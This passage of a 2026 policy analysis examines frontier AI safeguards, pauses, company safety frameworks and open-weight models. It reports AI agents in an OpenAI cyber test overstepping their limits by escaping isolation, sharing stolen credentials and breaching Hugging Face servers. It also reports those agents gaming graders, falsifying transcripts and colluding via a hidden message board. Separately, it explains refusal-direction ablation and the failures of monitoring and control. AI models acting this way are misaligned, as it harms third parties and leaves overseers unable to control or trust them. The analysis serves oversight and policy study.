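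The AI Security Institute, which attacks safeguards itself, provides better evidence of progress. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two models released six months apart. The Institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model, and more than seven hours in the newer one. The extra time is enough to put off many amateurs, but a terrorist group or a hostile government can spend seven hours on an attack. The Institute had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

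### Releasing a model to defenders first

Even if determined attackers can eventually get past a model's safeguards, its developer can still decide who gets the model first. Anthropic took this approach with Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to organisations that maintain widely used open-source software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws before criminals had an equally capable tool.

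凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) reports that, according to Amodei, Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February but did not release one to the public until June, when the safeguards were ready. He says the delay gave many companies time to prepare for AI that is very good at cyberattacks, but that Anthropic probably lost a large part of its lead over rivals by waiting.

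Most defenders had a head start of less than four months. Partners who joined when Anthropic announced the project had about two months before Claude Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June. If attackers could have bypassed its safeguards as Amazon's researchers soon did, the head start ended with the public release, regardless of what criminals could get elsewhere.

The partners also had many flaws to fix. Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that over 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Anthropic was right to withhold details of the flaws until maintainers had fixed them, but finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them. Anthropic has since found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to Freedom Bunker's summary of Amodei's November essay, but few organisations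 have its staff or its models.

Repairing only some of the flaws still helps, because an attack on well-defended software often needs several flaws in a row. If an attack needs three flaws and users have repaired half of all flaws at random, only one such attack in eight would still work. An old system that attackers can enter through a single unrepaired flaw doesn't get this benefit.

Defenders probably reached the flaws in some of the best-known software before attackers did. In June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the strongest openly available model whose cyber abilities American officials had measured, and it matched Claude Opus 4.6 rather than Mythos Preview. Criminals who relied on downloaded models therefore seem to have had weaker tools than the Glasswing partners. But attackers did not need to match Mythos Preview to cause harm. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026)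 mentions attacks during 2026 in which people used AI tools to breach government agencies and steal passwords. A public count of the flaws that Glasswing partners found, and of how many users had installed the fixes by June, would be much better evidence of whether defenders were first than Amodei's general claim.

Google has since taken a similar approach. On 30 September it said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Google's other releases may have limited the effect. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. If any of them matched Argon at cyberattacks, the selected users had a head start of at most seven weeks, which is less time than many organisations take to install an important patch.

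### What Anthropic paused in November

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". The company had found that its classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. He said this had delayed some launches. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage but treats the pause as part of a six-week delay, which came from a separate decision about training.

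| What Anthropic held back | Reason Amodei gives | How long |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Classifiers against misuse are not good enough | Until they improve, with no date |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, monitoring and controls | No length given |
| The start of training for the next model | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

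Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the release pause from the training delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* covers only the training delay. Depending on which report they read, people could think Anthropic had stopped launching models or had only rescheduled some work.

The pause does not withdraw any model already on sale, so customers could still use Fable 5.2, which came out three weeks before the essay. The words "general release" also seem to let Anthropic supply a new model to selected customers, as it does with Mythos 5.2. The pause therefore works like a staged release with no set date, in which the public waits for the classifiers.

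This is a better rule than a fixed delay for preventing misuse, because waiting thirty days does not help if nobody improves the classifier in that time. But Amodei did not name the models he was holding back or the standard the classifiers have to meet. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's delay to training, because only the company knew the original date and only the company decides when the work is good enough. The same is true of the release pause. Anthropic could make the pause easier to check by stating in advance how many hours a classifier must withstand attack by outside experts and what share of legitimate requests it may refuse. It could also let the AI Security Institute or a similar body publish the result.

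## Whether developers keep control during training and internal use

Filters and account monitoring protect the public from people who misuse a released model. Developers don't have to apply these safeguards to the copies they train, test and use themselves, and a law that requires checks only at release doesn't cover those copies either.

### What models do before release

Developers turn a language model into a capable agent largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task with real tools, such as a command line, and a program scores the attempt. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model therefore runs commands on the developer's computers long before anyone decides whether to release it. Testers later give it harder tasks, often with its safeguards switched off, and staff may use it to write code for the next model.

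Some of the most capable models stay inside the company for months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Earlier that year, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. A few weeks later, agents at OpenAI did something close to this.

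### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, using a test of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off its usual cyber filters to measure the most the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access, but the agents could all reach one shared internal service, from which they downloaded software.

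Agents had been misusing this service since May. During a training run that month, an agent left a note on the service asking other agents to upload a missing file it needed. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service. An internal team noticed some of this around then.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but said there was no need to stop it. The agents then overloaded the service, which failed on 4 July. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, inadvertently erasing the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response still didn't know that the agents had been communicating.

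The next day agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shared them. Agents used these credentials together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories by 13 July.

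Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the grading program to check how they had obtained the flags. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack gained them nothing.

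Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. Another hesitated, then carried on after a second agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Most of the agents had stopped by then because their test runs had ended. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its own network, where agents had gained administrator access to a group of research computers. It connected this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of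 the model mainly responsible.

That model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so even a perfect test at public release would not have prevented the attack.

### Which limits failed

Isolation failed because every agent could reach a shared service that had access to the internet. This left a way out even if each agent's virtual computer was well protected.

Monitoring failed because OpenAI hadn't applied it to these tests. The company already automatically scanned models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour during many training runs and most internal coding work. It says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That may well be right, but OpenAI has improved its monitors by studying this incident, and they may work less well on a different one.

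More alerts wouldn't have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several of the warnings it had. On 27 June the staff on call correctly identified what was happening but let it continue. Under a new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The change is sensible because staff who are unsure what an alert means will now stop the agents.

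OpenAI also now requires monitoring of all training and evaluations that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that played a smaller part in the attack. For its most capable models, the rule covers all use with tools, including everyday work by its staff.

Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They did not investigate the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response, so what is known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Three researchers spent six days at the company. They had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

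The two accounts also differ on how much agents tampered with the records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, by making it look as though they had run a different command. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Developers rely on such records to find out what went wrong, so they should keep a separate record that agents can't alter.

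METR wants companies to log incidents like the Hugging Face one and have independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of less serious incidents across the major AI companies.

### Whether training can improve behaviour

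Training had helped teach OpenAI's agents the habits behind the attack. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the exercise, copied the original and got a high score, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour increased during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

The same process can also discourage cheating. OpenAI is now expanding its use of grading programs that look at how an agent completed a task and reward it for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. If an agent could earn credit for saying that an ExploitGym task was impossible, it would have less reason to attack anyone. OpenAI is also training models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

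There is some evidence of progress. OpenAI reports that the share of misaligned outcomes on one internal test fell from 18.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. This is a large improvement, although at the lower rate 10,000 runs would still produce about 340 misaligned outcomes. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training against misbehaviour, because the two models differ in other ways.

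The AI Security Institute's results seem to support the opposite conclusion. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of simulation runs with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, although nobody had requested one. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent.

Both results can be true because the tests measure different things. A model completes an attack only if it tries and succeeds, so a more capable model can do more harm even if it misbehaves less often. Suppose, for illustration, that Sol tried to attack in 60 per cent of runs and succeeded in 10.5 per cent of those attempts, while Astra tried in only 40 per cent of runs but succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts. Sol would complete an attack in 6.3 per cent of all runs, and Astra in 29.2 per cent.

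OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. A good result with those protections is therefore little evidence of how the models would behave in a test without them. Training may also have improved behaviour in situations like those in OpenAI's internal test without changing it in the Institute's simulation.

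OpenAI's figure may be more relevant to customers who use Astra with its filters on. Testers often switch the filters off, so the Institute's result matters more to a developer deciding how securely to contain a model during testing. Developers also cannot assume that each new model will behave better than the last, as OpenAI found when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Pauses and safety cases

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. It also held back its largest planned training run while it used smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) shows that the pause lasted two weeks and that the large run resumed on 28 August.

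The first pause put OpenAI at a disadvantage against competitors that were still training. But the September delay that Lotz reports followed within weeks, after another model got round OpenAI's safeguards. The first pause had either been too short or not fixed the right problems. A pause makes later training safer only if the developer sets good conditions for restarting.

A safety case could supply those conditions. Before starting a large run, the developer might argue that the model is unlikely to try to escape, that the developer's computers would contain it if it tried, and that staff would notice and stop it in time. The second and third claims are especially valuable because they don't depend on the model behaving well. Before July, OpenAI would have struggled to defend either claim for its cyber tests.

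The developer would have to write the safety case before the model existed, so much of the evidence would come from smaller models and shorter runs, such as OpenAI's smaller runs in August. But small trials may not reveal dangers that appear only at scale. In the July tests, agents were more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and together they achieved things that none could have achieved alone. A trial with a few agents and short time limits might have shown no problems. A good safety case would therefore include trials with many agents working for a long time and list the warning signs that should stop the full run.

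OpenAI decided for itself when it had enough evidence to resume. An outside evaluator could say whether the evidence supported that decision, even without the power to block it.

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. WPXI reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

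Anthropic had partly disclosed the delay before he announced it on 30 November. Tech Trenches points out that the company told investors in a share prospectus on 26 October that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, to better protect the weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the filing is good evidence that Anthropic did change its plans. It doesn't show whether the company is using the time well. Anthropic can also keep improving the models it has already pretrained, and much recent progress has come from training after pretraining.

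### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as it promised in September, and OpenAI has made the same commitment. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October. That work began before this scheme and is separate from it, but it gives the best idea of what such evaluators could find.

Its researchers could compare what Anthropic had published with what it had written privately. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below a doubling, and that the company thought the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public statement sounded more certain than the company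 was, though it was not false.

This difference mattered because Anthropic uses the speed of its research to judge whether it needs stronger precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without inside access, METR would have had much less basis for questioning the company's judgement.

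The public can't check METR's work in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says publishing exactly what was speeding up the company's research could help others go faster too, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a fair reason to keep the details from rivals, but not from a regulator that could study them in confidence.

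Voluntary access also puts some pressure on evaluators. METR does not take payment from the companies, although it accepts free use of their models. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR admits that it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again when deciding what to publish, though it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator with a legal right of access wouldn't need to worry about being invited back.

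### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR estimates Anthropic's rate of model improvement in October 2026 at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, gives 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

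METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in research, though it is very uncertain about this number. By that estimate, if Anthropic is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. People still direct the work and use the models mostly as assistants.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because making employees faster does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. For example, if AI did half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, all the work together would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

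The estimate of a doubling could be too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, such as getting a program to work, and models may be improving more slowly at tasks without a clear right answer. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed to some extent. But the estimate could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

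Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's evidence does not establish that timeline, because a model can make researchers twice as fast without being able to replace them. But it gives developers and regulators a good reason to prepare, since at twice the earlier pace they have half as long to find and fix each problem.

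### What a waiting period does

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Amodei describes the waiting period as an experiment and wants the law to require one of 60 to 90 days.

The effect of a wait depends on how long each generation of models takes to produce. If a generation takes *T* days and the wait lasts *W* days, the number of generations in a year is 365/(*T* + *W*).

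| Length of wait | Generations a year if each takes 90 days | If each takes 45 days | If each takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 8.1 | 36.5 |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 6.2 | 15.2 |
| 60 days | 2.4 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

A 14-day wait reduces the number of generations by only about 13 per cent if each would otherwise take 90 days, but by 58 per cent if each would take 10. A wait therefore has the largest effect when AI has made research very fast, which is when people would find it hardest to keep up. However fast the research became, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year.

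Nobody knows whether a generation will ever take only 10 days. The three internal models that Anthropic finished between July and October were probably one to two months apart, so the 45-day column may be closest to Anthropic's current pace. But it may have trained some of them at the same time, and some may not count as advancing the frontier.

The table assumes that work on the next model stops completely during the wait, that the wait does not change how long the work takes, and that the developer wouldn't have paused anyway. It also assumes that each generation brings the same improvement, but a developer with fewer generations might try to gain more from each one.

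The first assumption is the least realistic, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If they worked 80 per cent as fast with it, they would do 48 days' work during a 60-day wait. A 90-day generation would then take 102 days instead of 150, and the company would produce 3.6 generations a year instead of 2.4. This is why Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day wait to cause only a short delay. If generations took 10 days, the older model would be a worse substitute, because the newest model researchers could use would be several generations out of date.

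A developer could also weaken the rule by relabelling its work. Researchers might learn from the same experiment how to make a model more reliable and more capable. Anthropic decides which purpose an experiment counts as serving, and which models advance the frontier. An embedded evaluator who could see how staff were using a new model would be well placed to check both decisions.

The wait also has to be long enough for the developer to find out what is wrong with the model. At OpenAI, 68 days passed between the first note on the message board and the alert that finally led the company to stop its tests. A 14-day wait from that note would have ended on 26 May, the day agents got onto the internet. A 60-day wait would have ended about a week before the alert. With the monitoring OpenAI now requires, 14 days might be enough to catch the same behaviour, but only if staff act on the first warning.

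## Whether limits survive competition and open models

A waiting period or a filter protects people only while the company keeps it, and keeping it costs money if a rival can sell a similar model. Even if every leading company kept its limits, a criminal could use a model from a developer that had none.

### What companies promise and what they keep

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) concludes that it is uncertain how well safety frameworks work in practice. One reason is that many frameworks commit the company to too little for anyone to tell whether it has complied.

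Stelling and colleagues scored 12 AI companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. On each criterion, a framework got 0 per cent if it did not mention the practice and up to 100 per cent if it committed the company to it in full detail. Saying the company "may" do something earned less than saying it will. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others checked the scores. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. A framework combining the best parts of all 12 would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could commit to far more by adopting what is already in each other's frameworks.

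Nine of the 12 frameworks scored zero for looking for unlisted dangers. Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. No company set a numerical standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

A company may also do less than it promised in writing. xAI promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which companies usually publish them. The model's cyber scores also exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published the next month, omitted those thresholds. The draft was not binding, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can remove it after a model exceeds it.

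Google DeepMind's framework also became vaguer. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, but the next version dropped the number. Six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks but had not done so when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. Stelling and colleagues are not fully independent, because their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third in the assessment.

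The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, and gave none higher than a C+. The Institute campaigns for limits on AI, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement against superintelligence, so a company's grade depends slightly on whether it agrees with the Institute.

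| Company | Framework score from Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade from the Future of Life Institute | Overall grade from the Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No framework | D− | D− |
| Alibaba | No framework | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F |
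| Mistral | No framework | F | F |

The two assessments agree fairly well on which companies are ahead. They are not fully independent, because the Institute judges frameworks under the same four headings as Stelling and colleagues. Both predate the attack on Hugging Face and what the companies did afterwards.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic had the best-known promise to stop. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But that version already said Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer had an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the total risk.

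Version 3 of the policy, released in February, removed the promise to pause alone. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for such a change is that a careful company that pauses alone hands the lead to less careful ones. The argument against it is that a company in a close race rarely has a significant lead, so the condition excuses it from pausing when it is most tempted to cut corners.

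Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for theirs. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. The Institute also finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned their promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, did so together on terms everyone could verify.

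Yet both companies soon held back, although no law required it. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September. In November, a few months after weakening its promise, Anthropic accepted a costly delay by putting off pretraining its next model.

But these delays lasted weeks, and most followed embarrassing incidents that had drawn attention from Congress and the public. The old pledge covered the harder case of a company having to stay stopped until it had adequate safeguards, even if a rival overtook it. No leading company has yet faced that choice in public, so the delays of 2026 are only weak evidence of what one would do.

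### Why a company might drop its limits

An example with invented figures shows why each of two companies might drop its limits even though both would be better off if neither did. Suppose they compete for sales of $20 billion a year. If they behave alike, each sells $10 billion. If only one drops its limits, it releases its models sooner and sells $14 billion, leaving $6 billion for the other. Keeping the limits costs a company $1 billion a year. Each company that drops them makes accidents more likely, which costs both companies an average of $3 billion a year in lawsuits, lost customers and hasty new rules. The table shows what each company has left, in billions of dollars.

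| | B keeps its limits | B drops its limits |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its limits** | A has 9, B has 9 | A has 2, B has 11 |
| **A drops its limits** | A has 11, B has 2 | A has 4, B has 4 |

If B keeps its limits, A gets $11 billion by dropping its own and $9 billion by keeping them. If B drops its limits, A gets $4 billion by dropping its own and $2 billion by keeping them. A therefore does better by dropping its limits in either case. B faces the same choice, so both drop their limits and end up with $4 billion each, though they could have had $9 billion each by keeping them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

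In either case, dropping the limits gains or preserves $4 billion in sales, saves $1 billion in costs and adds $3 billion in accident losses, for a net gain of $2 billion. A law can remove that gain in several ways.

A fine would have to cost the company more than $2 billion on average. If the regulator caught only half of all violations, each fine would have to exceed $4 billion. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, one four-thousandth of that. Such a fine may still embarrass a company, but it would hardly affect this calculation.

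Liability could work better. If the company that dropped its limits also had to pay for its rival's losses, accidents would cost it $6 billion, more than the $5 billion it gained. The public would bear most of the harm from a real accident, so making the company pay for that too would deter it more strongly. But liability fails for the worst catastrophes, because no company could pay for them.

A power to block unsafe models would take away the extra sales a company could gain by dropping its limits. Dropping them would then save the company $1 billion and lose it $3 billion, so it would have no reason to do so.

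Audits might help even without penalties, provided the companies expect to compete for years. Suppose each company keeps its limits as long as its rival does, and an audit reveals any change within a year. A company that drops its limits gains $2 billion in the first year, but its rival then drops its own, leaving each $5 billion a year worse off than if both had kept their limits. Without audits, a company could cheat for much longer, or might drop its limits because it wrongly suspected its rival of cheating.

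Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all had clauses that tied their safeguards to their competitors'. Stelling and colleagues point out that if one company lowers its standards, such clauses lower the standard for everyone else. A threat to match a rival's cuts can also discourage the rival from making them, but only if the companies can see what each other is doing. The White House accord would permit audits by different firms using different tests, which would make it harder to compare companies' safeguards.

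The example leaves out several things. With ten companies instead of two, one that ignored the others' threats could persuade the rest to give up their limits. A company that expected its next model to give it a permanent lead, perhaps through recursive self-improvement, would not care about losing $5 billion a year afterwards, so audits alone would not deter it. But executives may care about more than profit, and a company whose customers value safety may lose sales by dropping its limits. The delays of 2026 suggest that companies can see holding back as the better choice, at least after a serious incident.

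### How far open models trail

American audits and fines do little to restrain a foreign developer that publishes its weights. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight models. If these models were as good as the best closed ones, limits on closed models would prevent little misuse.

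Open models are somewhat behind closed ones. In September, Mozilla estimated the gap in general ability at just over four months. For cyberattacks, the American government's comparison of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 also points to a gap of about four months. Such estimates measure the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model reaching it.

That method can mislead in both directions. Developers may tune a model to well-known tests, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is. The gap also differs between tasks, so open models that trail by four months on average may not trail at all in the abilities a particular attack requires. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4, released in April, trailed American models on benchmarks. Three months later, Kimi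 K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat every rival in blind tests of one kind of programming, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Moonshot published the model's full weights on 27 July, 11 days after launch.

The estimates also usually count from a closed model's release, not from the end of its training. By Amodei's account, Anthropic held back its first Mythos-class model for about four months, so an open model that matched it four months after release would be about eight months behind. Defenders with early access can use the extra four months. Withholding a model may also slow imitators, who can't train models on its answers until they have access to it.

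A four-month lag is considerable when abilities grow quickly. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February, a model four months behind the leader can complete tasks about 55 per cent as long, and a model 12 months behind only about 17 per cent as long. But attackers eventually reach any fixed level of ability, and a flaw still unrepaired by then is as useful to them as it would have been four months earlier.

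### Why safeguards on a downloaded model come off

A company's filters are separate from the model, and Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that they do not necessarily come with a copy that someone runs elsewhere. Even if a developer supplied the filters along with the weights, a user could leave the filters off.

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so its effects are included in the download. But anyone who has the weights can change them again, most simply by training the model further on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. This takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the model originally, because the model already contains the information and the new training only has to remove the refusals.

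A user may be able to remove an open model's refusals without training it. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models. They recorded each model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, while it read harmful requests and then harmless ones. The average difference between the two gave a direction, *r*, that corresponded to refusing. If *x* is the model's activity at some point and *r* has length one, then *x* − (*x*·*r*)*r* is the same activity without the refusal component. They altered the weights so that the models could no longer produce this component. The models then mostly stopped refusing harmful requests and lost little of their other ability.

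CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* raises the same concern about DeepSeek's models, because users can alter their safety mechanisms as well as their functions. O'Brien and colleagues found that leaving dangerous text out of the training data is harder to undo. However, developers have to do this before they release a model.

### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

DeepSeek's previous models were free to download. In July, the Future of Life Institute gave the company a failing grade, partly because it had not published a framework. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published one that might lead it to withhold some future models.

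DeepSeek's risk management policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company places a model in one of three tiers for each risk separately, so a model that is mediocre overall can still face strict conditions if it is very good at cyberattacks. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the tiers.

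| Tier | How capable the model is in that area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | A passed safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight models, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | The same committee's approval, and written evidence that the remaining risk is well below the company's red lines |

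If DeepSeek might release a model for download, it tests the model without the safeguards it uses on its own service. This is the right test, because people who download the model can run it that way. The company approves a model for its website separately from releasing the weights, so it could sell access to a model without ever publishing the weights. Exame notes that DeepSeek's policy does not announce the withdrawal of any particular model.

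The tiers' main weakness is that they compare a model with other models rather than with a fixed level of danger. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of biological skills, the best closed model scores 60, and DeepSeek's new model scores 62. The new model is in L3. If the best open model scores 65 a year later, DeepSeek's model is in L1, although it can do as much harm as before. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a model does little good if people can already download an equal one. But if every developer used the same rule, the least careful developer would determine what the others could release.

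The evidence for a safety margin also comes from inside DeepSeek. The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's teams, and the company can choose whether to invite outside experts. The Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026) reports that, according to DeepSeek, its red lines are based mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that has only just begun. Without published figures, nobody outside the company can tell how close a model came to a red line. If DeepSeek stays behind the frontier, as V4 was in April, the strictest tier may rarely apply.

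Still, the policy suggests that Chinese companies will accept some limits, which weakens the argument that limits on American companies are useless. Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. Zhipu planned to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by up to two weeks. These steps go well beyond usual practice. According to Actualno, the research firm SemiAnalysis found in October that nine leading Chinese companies had published safety test results for only about 31 of their 857 models (3.6 per cent). Many of the others were probably minor versions that posed little danger, but outsiders had no test results to confirm this.

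### China's government and the talks with Washington

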